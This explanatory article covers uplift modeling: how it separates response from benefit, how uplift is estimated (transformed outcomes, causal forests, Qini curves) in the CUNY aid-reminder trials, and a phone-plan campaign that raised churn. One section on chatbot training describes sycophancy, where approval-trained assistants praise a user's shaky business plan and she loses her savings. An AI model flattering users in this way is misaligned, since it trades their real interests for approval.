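# Uplift modeling and the gap between causing a response and causing benefit

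## Response, uplift and benefit

Uplift modeling is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much an action, such as a letter, a discount or a phone call, changes the chance that a person does what the sender wants. Companies use the estimates to decide whom to contact. Banks and phone operators were early users, and *Uplift Modeling*, a tutorial from the travel site Booking.com (Moraes, Proença and colleagues, 2023), lists Facebook, Amazon and Uber among the later ones. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign used "persuasion" models to decide which voters to approach. These were equivalent to uplift models, according to *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study by the University of Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt University for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research.

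Uplift models estimate whether an email made someone buy, but not whether buying did that person any good. Here, the response is the recorded behavior that a company wants more of, such as a purchase, a renewal, a return visit or a thumbs-up. Uplift is how much an action changes the probability of that response, compared with not taking the action. Benefit is the change the action causes in how well off the person is. Marketers use "benefit" differently. When Moraes and colleagues write about weighing the "potential benefit caused by a promotion" against its costs, they mean benefit to the company.

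### The response with and without the action

A company can either send a customer an email or not. Her response is 1 if she buys within the month and 0 if she doesn't. Y(1) is the response she would have with the email, and Y(0) is the response she would have without it. The effect of the email on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which can be +1, 0 or −1.

Nobody can see that difference, because the company either sends the email or doesn't. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), he gives the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. No one can observe the score she would have earned on the standard program. Emailing a customer in March, leaving her alone in April and comparing the two months shows the email's effect only if she would respond the same way in either month and the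 March email no longer affects her in April. Holland points out that assumptions of this sort are usually untestable.

His other way out gives up on the individual. The average of the differences across a population equals the difference between two averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The company can estimate the two terms on the right from different people. It picks at random who gets the email, records the purchase rate in each group and subtracts one from the other. *Generating Incremental Sales*, a 2007 paper from Stochastic Solutions, a consultancy that sells uplift modeling, gives an example in which 1.7% of customers who got a mailing made a purchase, compared with 1.3% of those who did not, for an uplift of 0.4 percentage points. The random choice matters because a company that emailed its most loyal customers and compared them with everyone else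 would mostly be measuring loyalty.

An average over everybody does not help much in deciding whom to contact, so the modeler brings in what the company knows about each customer (age, past purchases, length of contract), written x. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, set the two kinds of model side by side:

- response model: P(purchase | x, contacted)
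- uplift model: P(purchase | x, contacted) − P(purchase | x, not contacted)

The customers whom the company left alone play no part in the first formula. Radcliffe and Surry think the name "response model" has done real damage, since "response" sounds causal and the model counts everyone who bought after the mailing, including those who had already decided to. A customer's uplift score, for its part, is an estimate for people who share her recorded characteristics. It is still not her own Y(1) − Y(0). (How analysts fit such models is a matter for the student aid reminders.)

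### Four kinds of customer

If each person has a fixed response with the action and a fixed response without it, there are only four kinds of person.

| | Buys if not contacted | Does not buy if not contacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Buys if contacted** | Sure thing | Persuadable |
| **Does not buy if contacted** | Sleeping dog | Lost cause |

The scheme comes from work by Nicholas Radcliffe and Patrick Surry, who took up the problem around 1996 while consulting and building marketing software. They outlined their approach, which they called "differential response", in a 1999 paper. The four labels came later, on Radcliffe's blog, Scientific Marketer. His 2007 post *The Fundamental Campaign Segmentation* called the sure things "Dead Certs" and the people whom a sales message puts off "Boomerangs". He dropped "Dead Certs" within weeks as too British. "Sleeping dogs", at first his term for customers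 whom a company drives away by trying to keep them, came to cover the whole fourth type. Statisticians still build on the pair's methods. *Significance-First Splitting* (Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh, 2026) tries to combine Radcliffe and Surry's way of finding subgroups with the valid statistical inference that their method lacks.

Sleeping dogs do exist in retention campaigns, where a company contacts customers it expects to lose. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away* describes a mobile operator whose campaign raised the share of customers leaving from 9% to 10%. The operator had contacted a million customers and held back 100,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Radcliffe's explanation is that the customers most likely to leave are unhappy, many of them stay only because canceling is a hassle, and a call from the company can prompt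 them to do it.

That phone call is bad for the operator, but it may have helped a customer who had spent months paying for a service she disliked. The four names describe people from the sender's point of view, and neither "persuadable" nor "sleeping dog" indicates what is in the person's interests.

The types are also less observable than the table suggests. In any group, the purchase rate with the message is the share of persuadables plus the share of sure things. Without the message, it is the share of sure things plus the share of sleeping dogs. Uplift is the difference between the two rates, so it equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. Suppose a group buys at 20% with a message and 5% without it. The group could be 15% persuadables and 5% sure things, or 20% persuadables and 5% sleeping dogs with no sure things. Both mixes produce the same purchase rates,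 so even a larger experiment couldn't distinguish them. Radcliffe's working version, in Scientific Marketer's *Neither A Response Modeller nor a Penetration Modeller Be* (2007), therefore replaces fixed types with two probabilities per customer, and defines a persuadable as someone whose chance of buying rises markedly with contact.

Stochastic Solutions' sales paper describes what happened when a large North American bank used a response model to target a mailing. A trial mailing to random customers had raised the purchase rate for an expensive product from about 0.9% to about 1.1%, which easily covered its cost. The bank then built a response model and mailed the 30% of customers whom the model ranked highest. This mailing produced practically no extra sales, because those customers were sure things, who bought at practically the same rate as similar customers who got no letter. When the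 bank selected 30% with an uplift model instead, it made about three times as many extra sales as a random mailing of the same size would have produced.

The consultancy stands to gain from this story, and it altered the figures slightly for confidentiality. It also concedes that response models sometimes do just as well. If almost nobody buys without the message, the second term of the uplift formula is close to zero and the two models give essentially the same predictions. Both models can also rank customers the same way when the message influences the keenest customers most, as Radcliffe had seen with some mail-order catalogs.

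### Three groups and a 10-dollar product

So the bank was right to switch models if its aim was extra sales. But extra sales don't necessarily mean that customers benefit, as an invented example shows. A seller has a 10-dollar product and can afford to send a message advertising it to one of three groups, each of 1,000 people. "Gain" in the table is what the product turns out to be worth to an extra buyer, minus the price.

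| Group | Buy without message | Buy with message | Extra buyers | Gain per extra buyer | Net effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 61% | 10 | +6 dollars | +60 dollars |
| B | 5% | 20% | 150 | −4 dollars | −600 dollars |
| C | 10% | 18% | 80 | +5 dollars | +400 dollars |

A seller using a response model messages group A, because its 61% purchase rate is the highest, and gets 10 extra sales. A seller using an uplift model messages group B and gets 150 extra sales. Someone choosing on the customers' behalf would message group C.

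When the seller upgrades from the response model to the uplift model, extra revenue rises from 100 dollars to 1,500, but customers go from a gain of 60 dollars to a loss of 600. Customers do worse because the improved causal inference finds the people whom the message could move, and in this example those people should have kept their money. The seller could not have seen this harm in the sales records, where groups B and C both show substantial uplift and B's is larger.

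The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that the message puts nobody off buying, so there are no sleeping dogs and the extra buyers are exactly the persuadables. The second is that the message changes nothing for people who would buy anyway and doesn't harm or even annoy people who never buy.

The ranking of the groups depends on the second assumption. If the message includes a one-dollar coupon and, for simplicity, purchase rates stay the same, each of the 600 sure things in group A is a dollar better off, and the group's total rises to 670 dollars. Group C's total rises only to 580 dollars and group B still loses 400, so group A is now the best group for customers. Stochastic Solutions counts a coupon for a sure thing as a double waste, the cost of the contact plus the cost of the discount. That is true for the seller, but the customer saves a dollar. Uplift in purchases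 is zero by definition for a sure thing, whether or not the message benefits her.

### Three standards of benefit

The gains and losses in the table are invented. In a real case, someone has to define what makes a buyer better off, and there are broadly three ways to do it.

The first standard measures benefit by what people choose. If a customer paid 10 dollars for something, it was worth at least 10 dollars to her. On this standard no willing buyer ever loses, so group B's minus 4 is impossible. This is a sensible default for most purchases, but it gives two answers for persuadables, the people who make up the uplift, because by definition they choose one thing with the message and the opposite without it. Their choices alone don't show which answer is right. The better guide to what is good for them is presumably the choice they make with the message if it told them something true and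 useful, and the choice they make without it if it rushed them.

A second standard is what people endorse when they are well informed or looking back. The best-known version comes from the literature on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that forbid nothing and leave incentives roughly as they were. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) explains that the goal is welfare, and that people's own judgments are a good, if imperfect, test of it. He also asks whether the judgment that counts should be the one people make before the nudge or after it. The economist Robert Sugden had already objected that Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* switches between two readings of the phrase, and that it would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. A seller can apply this standard by asking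 customers a month after the sale whether they would buy the product again, knowing what they know now. Their answers may be unreliable, because people defend their purchases and a message strong enough to change a decision may also change how they remember it.

The third standard uses measured outcomes, such as money saved, exams passed or illness avoided. Its major practical advantage is that the experiment that estimates uplift can also estimate this kind of benefit, if someone records the outcome for both groups. The calculation is the same subtraction, with savings or test scores in place of purchases. Its weakness is that someone other than the people affected chose which outcome counts as a benefit.

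The three can differ for the same person. A man signs up for a gym after a promotional call, regrets the expense all year, and ends the year with lower blood pressure. He gained if we go by his choice to sign up or by his blood pressure, but lost if we go by his own later judgment.

### Who is to judge?

Many people will object that a researcher has no business recording a benefit of minus 4 dollars for an adult who chose to buy something with her own money. The classic source for this objection is John Stuart Mill. On Riley's reading, the argument Mill thought most important is that competent people sometimes act rashly, but nobody else is better placed to judge what is good for them by their own idea of the good. Outsiders know less about a buyer's life than she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds another argument. If part of a good life is running it oneself,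 then overriding someone's decision takes away some of the good that the intervention was meant to deliver.

Mill's argument, however, requires that the person have whatever information is readily available to the public, and others may have to supply it. In his example, a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge has chosen to cross, but his choice is no evidence that he wants to fall into the river. Later writers distinguished mistakes about facts from mistakes about values, which the encyclopedia illustrates with someone about to jump out of a window. A "weak" paternalist may hold him back if he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not if he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

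Group B could fall on either side of that line. If the 150 extra buyers thought the product would last five years and it lasts one, they were mistaken about a fact and would count the purchase as a loss themselves. If they knew exactly what they were getting and the researcher just finds it tacky, there is no loss to record. Pressure is closer to the first case. A countdown timer or a guilt-inducing plea can lead a buyer to make a purchase she would not have made with a quiet minute to think, so the purchase is poor evidence of what she wants.

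A simpler reply starts from the encyclopedia's definition of paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's own good. Finding out whether buyers ended up better off doesn't interfere with anyone. Nor does deciding not to message group B, unless the message contained something those customers had a right to know. The message is the only thing here that could influence their decisions, and without it the product is still for sale and 50 of them will buy it.

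However, I don't think the objection disappears, and it is strongest when measured outcomes are used alone. For example, a researcher who counts only money will record every concert ticket as a loss, even if the buyer enjoyed the concert.

### Approval as a response

A chatbot assistant begins as a language model, a program that developers fit to a huge body of text so that it can plausibly continue any passage. To turn it into an assistant, they collect approval signals, such as paid raters' choices between two answers or users' thumbs-up clicks. People cannot rate every answer the program might produce, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. In a common version, the reward model gives each answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) matches as closely as possible how often people prefer answer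 A to answer B. Equal scores mean that people should prefer each answer half the time, and a 2-point lead for A means that about 88% of people should prefer A. The developers then use the reward model to score many of the assistant's answers and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In the mailing example's terms, the answer is the action and approval is the response. A reward model built on comparisons is closer to an uplift model than to a response model, because its formula uses only the difference between two answers to the same question, so a rater's general generosity cancels out. Raw counts of thumbs-up lack this protection, since a grateful user with an easy question is a sure thing. But the formula has no term for benefit. Someone who asks whether a shaky business plan is sound may well prefer the answer that praises it and then lose her savings, which puts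 her in group B. Developers call such flattery sycophancy. Training on approval also changes the answers themselves, for every user, in whatever direction raises the predicted score, whereas the marketer only looked for the people a fixed message would persuade.

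## Student aid reminders: how uplift is estimated and used

College students in the United States must file the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA) every year to get federal grants or loans. At the community colleges of the City University of New York (CUNY), about 40% of the students who receive aid in their first year do not complete the form for their second, according to *Behavioral case study #1*, which describes one attempt to increase refiling. *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow*, a nationwide study of college freshmen, put the loss at about 3,550 dollars in federal aid for low-income students in good standing who returned for a second year without refiling.

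If benefit means money for college, an extra aid application prompted by a reminder is about as close to a benefit as a recorded response gets. Aid reminders are therefore a good case for learning how analysts estimate uplift, because most of the explanation can set aside whether students should want what the sender wants.

### The experiment

In 2017 and 2018, CUNY and ideas42, an organization that designs behavioral interventions, ran two randomized trials of student aid reminders with over 53,000 students in total. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) used the data to study which students the reminders had influenced.

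The trials included students who had not renewed their aid application by February. The colleges wanted them to file by June 30, a non-binding "priority" deadline. Students can still file in August, but those who file by June have their aid settled before the semester starts and don't have to pay their own way while they wait. All students got the colleges' usual emails. The treatment group also got extra emails and, in the sample schedule from one college, ten text messages between March and the end of May. One text was a reminder that many people renew in 30 minutes or less, and another gave the room number and opening hours of the financial aid lab.

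In 2017, 43% of the students who got the extra messages filed by the deadline, compared with 37% of those who didn't. The average uplift was 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6. In 2018, the uplift was 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%.

Athey and colleagues then supposed that the colleges could message only some of the students. To choose well, the colleges would need to know the uplift for each kind of student, as described by recorded characteristics x such as age, grades and credits earned. Statisticians call this uplift the conditional average treatment effect.

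### Two models, subtracted

The most obvious method uses two ordinary prediction models. The analyst fits one to the students who got the texts and the other to the students who did not, each predicting the chance of filing. For a new student, she runs both models and subtracts the second prediction from the first.

*Uplift Regression* (2019), a guide to a statistical software package, credits Hansotia and Rukstales with a version in which both models are logistic regressions. Each model computes a weighted sum, s, of the student's characteristics and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s).

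Subtracting one model's prediction from the other's is correct in principle and often disappointing in practice. Zhao, Fang and Simchi-Levi (2017), in *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types*, blame a mismatch between what the analyst trains the models to do and what she wants from them. Here, each model is fitted to predict filing, not the difference a text makes. Suppose that grades strongly predict filing but have nothing to do with how students react to texts. Both models will be fitted closely to grades, whose effect then cancels in the subtraction, but the models' errors don't cancel. If one model is 3 points too high for some student and the other is 3 points too low, the uplift score is off by 6 points, about the size of the whole average effect in 2017.

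### The transformed outcome

A second method replaces each student's outcome with a new number whose average is the uplift, so that one model is enough. *Causal Inference Based Single-branch Ensemble Trees For Uplift Modeling* (2023) credits it to Athey and Guido Imbens. Let Y be 1 if the student filed and 0 if not, T be 1 if she was in the group that got texts and 0 if not, and p be the probability of landing in that group. In a randomized trial the analyst knows p, because she set it. The transformed outcome is

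Z = Y × (T − p) / (p × (1 − p))

When p is one half, as in 2017, Z is +2 for students who got the texts and filed, −2 for students who filed without getting the texts, and 0 for everyone who did not file.

These values make no sense as descriptions of individual students, but their average is correct. Take 100 similar students, 50 of whom get texts. If 22 of those 50 file and 18 of the other 50 do, the Z values add up to 44 − 36 = 8, and their average is 0.08. This matches the uplift of 8 percentage points, the difference between filing rates of 44% and 36%. In general, students with texts make up a share p of any group, so dividing their outcomes by p and averaging over the whole group gives their filing rate. Dividing the other students' outcomes by 1 − p does the same for them. The average Z is therefore the difference between the two filing rates.

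So any program that can predict a number from x can predict uplift. But Z is noisy: at filing rates of 43% and 37%, its standard deviation is about 1.26, roughly 20 times the average effect of 0.064. Analysts can reduce this noise by subtracting a predicted value from Y before they multiply, which leaves the average of Z unchanged. Athey and colleagues use this kind of correction when they score their targeting rules.

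### Uplift trees and causal forests

A decision tree sorts people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. Someone building an ordinary tree to predict filing looks for the questions that best separate students who file from students who don't. In an uplift tree, the questions have to separate students whom the texts influence a lot from students whom they influence little. With invented numbers for two possible first questions, the difference looks like this:

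| Group | File without texts | File with texts | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better grades | 55% | 61% | 6 points |
| Worse grades | 25% | 31% | 6 points |
| Still enrolled | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| Dropped out | 37% | 40% | 3 points |

An uplift tree would split students first by enrollment, whereas an ordinary tree would start with grades, which are far better at predicting who files. The program then looks for further splits inside each group and stops when the groups become too small. A new student's uplift score is the difference, within her final group, between the filing rates of students who were sent reminders and students who weren't.

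To choose the best split, some programs compare the two uplifts directly, and others use a statistical test or a measure of distance between distributions. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the split that would raise the overall response most if each group then got whichever action works best for it. By that rule, splitting on either question in the table gains nothing, because sending the texts is the better choice in all four groups. Their criterion suits a sender choosing among several messages better than one who can send a single message to only some people.

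A single tree is unstable, since a few students can change its first question and everything below it. Athey and colleagues therefore used a causal forest, which combines many trees. Their program

1. drew 3,000 random resamples of the students and grew a tree on each, with splits that made the estimated effects differ as much as possible;
2. counted, for a student with characteristics x, how often each student in the trial fell into the same final group as x, and used the counts as weights;
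3. took the weighted filing rate among students who got the texts and subtracted the weighted filing rate among those who did not.

Another safeguard, called "honesty", is that the program never uses a student's outcome both to draw a set of groups and to estimate the effect within those same groups. Without this rule, it would tend to find groups in which the students who were sent texts happened to file more often, and then report the coincidence as a large effect.

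The forest's estimates for 2017 ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points. Athey and colleagues found no sign that the texts discouraged anyone from filing, so this trial seems to have had no sleeping dogs. The clearest pattern was that students who had dropped out by the spring responded less. Splitting students by enrollment alone separated large effects from small ones about as well as splitting them into two groups by the forest's scores.

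The sizes of the estimates were less reliable than their order. Athey and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes for students whose data had not been used to train the forest. When two students' predicted effects differed by 10 points, their actual effects differed by only about 5.5 to 8 points on average, depending on the year and the data used.

### Scoring a ranking with the Qini curve

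Analysts cannot check the uplift score of an individual student, but they can check whether reminders had a larger effect on the students ranked highest than on those ranked lowest. They usually do this with the Qini curve, which Radcliffe described in 2007.

Take an invented trial with 2,000 students, half of whom got texts. The analyst ranks all of them by predicted uplift, cuts the list into quarters and counts filers. (Each quarter here happens to hold 250 students from each arm. If the numbers were unequal, she would rescale the count for students without texts.)

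| Quarter by predicted uplift | Filers, with texts | Filers, without texts | Extra filers | Running total | Running total for a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 125 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Second | 115 | 95 | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Third | 100 | 90 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Lowest | 65 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 60 |

The Qini curve plots the running total of extra filers, divided by the 1,000 students who got texts, against the share of students targeted. It starts at zero and ends at the overall uplift, here 6 points. A random order gives a straight line between those two points, and a good ranking gives a curve above it. Targeting the top-ranked half of students yields 45 of the 60 extra filers, or 75%, compared with 50% for a random half. If the analyst reversed the ranking, the first half would yield only 15 of the 60, and the curve would fall below the line.

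*Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) defines the Qini coefficient as the area between the curve and the line. The gaps here are 10, 15 and 10 filers at the three interior points, which gives an area of 0.00875. Averaged over every possible budget, from texting nobody to texting everybody, this ranking produces 8.75 more filers per 1,000 students than choosing students at random would.

Zhao and colleagues object that Qini curves only approximate what the sender wants to know, which is how many people would respond if he used the rule. They estimate that number directly by keeping only the people whose random assignment matched the rule and weighting each by the inverse of the probability of that assignment. For the rule "text the top half", that means the 240 texted filers in the top two quarters and the 150 untexted filers in the bottom two. Each assignment had a probability of one half,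 so doubling both counts gives 780 filers out of 2,000, or 39%. Texting nobody would give 34.5% and texting everybody 40.5%, so the rule gets 4.5 of the 6 available points, which is again 75%. The two methods agree here because the example is perfectly balanced, but they can differ when it isn't.

Either method overstates a model's performance if the analyst scores the model on the students she used to build it. To avoid this, Athey and colleagues divided the students into ten parts and ranked the students in each part with a model fitted to the other nine.

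### Why texting the unlikely filers did badly

On the 2017 data, texting the half of students with the highest causal forest scores would have raised filing from 36.5% to 41.2%, about 68% of the gain from texting everyone. Texting a random half would have produced half the gain. Texting the half least likely to file would have produced less than a third, raising filing to only about 38.5%.

Too many of the students who were unlikely to file were lost causes, in the terms of the four customer types. A text message removes only small obstacles, such as forgetting the form or not knowing where to get help with it. Athey and colleagues think that students who were unlikely to file without the reminder were also unlikely to be convinced by it, and that it worked best on those who were already close to filing. Some of the unlikely filers had presumably left college and had no use for next year's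 aid. Starting with unlikely filers appeals to colleges because these students seem to need the reminder most, have the most room to improve, and can be identified from old records without an experiment.

The best rule in the study was much simpler than the forest. It started from a prediction of each student's chance of filing without the texts and assumed that the texts add the same amount, β, to every student's log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is now the chance of filing. The estimated effect is therefore largest for students whose chance of filing is near 50%. A β of 0.25 would raise a student's chance from 37% to 43%. It would add about 6 points at 50%, but little more than 1 at 5% or 95%. Choosing half the students with this model captured about 75% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 84%. The forest's interval ran from 60% to 77%, which overlaps,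 so the simple model may not be better.

Texting the *most* likely filers first also worked well, and beat the forest when the budget covered a large share of students. Before the trial, someone could have defended either this rule or its opposite, and it took an experiment to show which worked better.

### Why effects are harder to estimate than response rates

A one-parameter model did at least as well as 3,000 trees because the baseline filing rate is easier to learn than uplift. The college can learn the baseline by observing whether students without texts file, but it can't observe any individual student's uplift.

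Sampling error makes this worse. The 2017 trial had about 12,600 students in each arm, so the standard error of each arm's filing rate is roughly 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is 0.6 points, the figure that Athey and colleagues report for the average effect. To target reminders, an analyst also has to know whether the effect is larger in one group than in another. If she splits the students into two halves, the standard error of the difference between their effects is about 1.2 points, twice that of the average effect, so she would need four times as many students to measure the difference as precisely. Differences between groups are also usually smaller than the average effect. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, she needs 16 times as many students to be equally sure that it exists.

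A trial large enough to show that reminders work can therefore be too small to show which students they work for. Simple assumptions help, as long as they are roughly right, because they leave less to estimate. In simulations based on the 2017 students, Athey and colleagues found that the simple model performed better when effects varied as little as they seemed to in the real data, and that the forest performed better when effects varied three times as much.

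### Risk or effect in other programs

Social agencies commonly predict how badly each person will do without help and first serve those with the worst predicted outcomes. Researchers call this risk-based targeting, and it is the approach that failed with the aid reminders. Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared it with targeting by estimated effect in five randomized trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee.

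Risk-based targeting looked better in these trials than in the student aid case. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more from the program, and serving them first tended to work better than choosing at random, although the confidence intervals overlapped in all five. Targeting by estimated effect clearly beat targeting by risk only in the kindergarten trial. In three of the others, the two methods performed about equally well. Sharma and Wilder conclude that trials of this kind mostly have too little data to predict who will gain.

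They also tried a version in which the effect-based rule could partly use people's actual outcomes, and it easily beat risk-based targeting in all five trials. It usually kept its lead when they biased the estimates by selectively deleting up to 40% of the data, and when they gave more weight to gains for high-risk people. Risk-based targeting typically came out ahead only if a policymaker valued a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. But a rule that uses actual outcomes can pick people who simply got lucky, which makes it look better than it is. The exercise is therefore better evidence of the value of perfect knowledge than of what a better model could deliver.

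Need and effect seem to have no general relationship. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a program for unemployed workers in which officials had a good model of how long each person would stay out of work, but the model's predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services.

There can also be moral reasons to serve the worst-off first, whatever the effect. A Qini curve counts every extra filer equally. If aid keeps a struggling student in college but only spares a comfortable one some paperwork in August, the ranking that produces the most extra filers may not do students the most good. Athey and colleagues suggest giving more weight to students with a low chance of filing, or using the estimates to see whom the texts fail to reach and designing something better for them. They also concede that targeting has limited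 value here. Texts are cheap and did no visible harm, so the colleges could send them to everyone.

### What happened to the aid?

All the CUNY figures above count students who filed by June 30. By that measure, a student is persuadable whether they would otherwise have filed in August or never filed, but only a student who would never have filed was certain to miss out on federal aid. Early filing is a surrogate, an outcome measured in place of the ones that matter, which here are receiving aid and continuing to study.

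None of the three accounts estimates whether the reminders got students in these trials more money or kept them in college. Athey and colleagues report neither outcome. *Behavioral case study #1* also reports results only up to early filing, and ideas42 writes only that its messages "could" bring in millions of dollars in extra aid if colleges used them widely.

*Financial Aid Nudges* (Page, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest comparison, an experiment from the same spring with a national sample of 9,881 students. The treatment group received texts about aid renewal between February and May 2017. Among students who had not filed before the texts began, 12.2% of the control group had filed by week 11, and the texts had added 2.1 percentage points. By week 34, 29.2% of the control group had filed, and the difference had shrunk to 0.7 points, well within chance. Measuring only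 through April would therefore have made the texts look successful. The texts did not detectably increase the share of students who received federal aid, the months they spent enrolled or the number who finished a degree.

The same thing may not have happened in New York. The national texts had a much smaller effect, and about half of the students were no longer enrolled when the texts started. Around 20% opted out at the first message, which came from an organization most had probably never heard of. One student replied, "who is this". The CUNY texts came from the university and directed students to a room on campus. Page and colleagues also had no data on state and college aid, which, unlike federal grants, can run out before late filers apply. In an earlier trial they describe, phone calls increased on-time refiling and brought students somewhat more aid, mainly from the state, but didn't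 make them more likely to return the next year.

The most encouraging result comes from Castleman and Page's *Freshman year financial aid nudges* (2016). Community college freshmen who got texts about renewing their aid were almost 14 percentage points more likely to stay enrolled through the spring of their second year. The trial had only about 800 students, Inside Higher Ed reported, and students at four-year colleges showed no effect. It also did not measure refiling, so nobody knows whether aid was the reason the community college students stayed.

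Larger trials have been discouraging. Kellie Bird and colleagues tested a national and a state campaign to get students to apply for aid, which together reached over 800,000 students. In *Nudging at Scale* (2021), they reported no effect on aid received or college enrollment for any subgroup, a result that a small sample cannot explain. In *Demystifying college costs* (2022), Linos, Reddy and Rothstein found that simpler letters raised registrations for a scholarship by 9%, and letters telling students that they belonged in college raised them by 11%, but neither increased the number of students who received the scholarship.

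In a 2015 trial, the federal student aid office emailed about 195,000 first-year borrowers whom it considered likely to drop out, urging them either to renew their aid or to prepare to repay their loans. It had first tested four subject lines and kept the one that the most people opened, "You did not renew your FAFSA". The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Students at Risk to Withdraw* reports that 37.5% of the emailed borrowers were enrolled the following spring, compared with 38.5% of those who got no email. The drop was larger among students from poorer families. The email mentioned leaving as well as renewing, and the evaluators think it may have led some students to quit sooner than they otherwise would have. Students who were going to leave anyway may be glad to have borrowed less. But the emails did harm by the office's own standard, continued study, and this harm did not show up in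 the open rates.

CUNY could measure what its reminders achieved by comparing aid payments and enrollment in the two randomly chosen groups. Using those outcomes to decide which students to remind would be much harder. Suppose that one in four of the extra early filers would otherwise never have filed. The effect on receiving any federal aid is then at most 1.6 points, with a standard error still around 0.6, which is precise enough to detect an average effect. But if the students were split into two halves, the difference in effect between them would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a model trained to find the students who gain aid would rank them mostly by noise. Early filing offers a signal four times as strong, so even an analyst with no commercial motive would be tempted to train on it instead.

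## Phone plan recommendations that made customers leave

Phone companies sometimes try to keep customers by recommending plans that suit them better, on the theory that people who overpay are more likely to leave. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016), in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, tested this with a company in South America. ("Churn" means customers leaving.) The response the company wanted was for customers to stay. The obvious benefit to a customer would be a lower bill for the same phone use, so the recommendation should have been good for both sides.

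### The offer

The company was the second largest of three in its market. Its customers bought a fixed amount of credit each month and got a bonus on top. A 30-dollar plan, for example, came with 40 dollars of credit. Customers who ran out could buy more, but without a bonus. Plans renewed automatically, and customers could change plans or leave at the end of any month.

A heavy user on a small plan therefore misses some of the bonus. Suppose every plan had the same one-third bonus. A customer who uses 120 dollars' worth of service a month would pay 107 dollars on a 39-dollar plan: 39 for the plan, which covers 52 dollars' worth of service, and 68 in top-ups for the rest. On a 63-dollar plan she would pay 99 dollars and save 8. But if her use fell to 70 dollars' worth, she would pay 57 dollars on the small plan and 63 on the large one.

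The researchers selected 64,147 customers who had spent more than 47 dollars in each of the previous three months. On average, their plans cost about 37 dollars a month and they spent about 114 dollars a month in total. Each would have paid less in all three months on at least one of the company's two largest plans, which cost 47 and 63 dollars. The company phoned 54,089 of them, chosen at random, and recommended these plans. Anyone who switched to one within a month got 15 dollars of extra credit in each of the next three months. The company did not contact the other 10,058.

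| In the next three months | Not called | Called |
|---|---|---|
| Left the company | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Moved to a recommended plan | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Moved to another plan | 5.1% | 6.2% |

The call raised the share of customers who left by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. That was almost twice the 1.9-point increase in the share who moved to a recommended plan, which suited their past use.

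The customers who accepted the offer make the campaign look more successful than it was. Only 828 people accepted, and 5.9% of them left, slightly less than the 6.4% of customers who got no call. But these 828 had selected themselves, and people who are planning to leave rarely sign up for a bigger plan. Among those who turned the offer down, 10.1% left. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) describes an older campaign in which the customers who refused an offer also left at a high rate, but the data could not show whether the offer had unsettled them or they were going to leave anyway. The South American experiment settles this question because it included customers who got no call.

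### Inertia and past bills

Ascarza and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the call reduced customers' inertia. Many people stay on a plan because it renews automatically and they never think about it. The call got customers to think about their plan and showed them that changing was easy, and some may then have looked at other companies' offers.

To test this, the researchers looked at customers who had turned down the offer and so had no extra credit to gain by changing plans. Of these, 8.18% changed plans, compared with 6.54% of the customers who got no call. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics that predicted who would accept. This is good evidence that the call led people to reconsider their plans. The researchers acknowledge that they are only guessing that it also led customers to switch to rival companies, because they could not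 see where anyone went.

The other explanation is that the call drew attention to how much people had been spending. Ascarza called it a "wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. The call's effect depended on past use, which supports this explanation. It raised the share who left by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month, and by 2.7 points among steadier ones. The increase was 4.6 points among customers whose spending was falling and 2.4 points among those whose spending was rising.

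This evidence is weaker. Nobody asked customers what the call had made them notice. People with erratic or falling use also had another reason to be unimpressed, since a higher fixed fee suits them least. If alarm at past bills were the main cause, the call should have had a much larger effect on customers who spent a lot on top-ups. The effect was 3.9 points for those who spent more than 60 dollars a month on them and 3.4 points for the rest. The researchers did find a clearer relationship between top-up spending and the call's effect when they stopped assuming it was linear.

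Customers may have left simply because they disliked getting calls from their phone company. The researchers checked this against another of the company's campaigns, which offered a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month contract. Among customers who did not take that offer, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of customers the company had not contacted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But that campaign used text messages and went to customers on a different kind of plan, so it provides little evidence about how annoying a phone call is.

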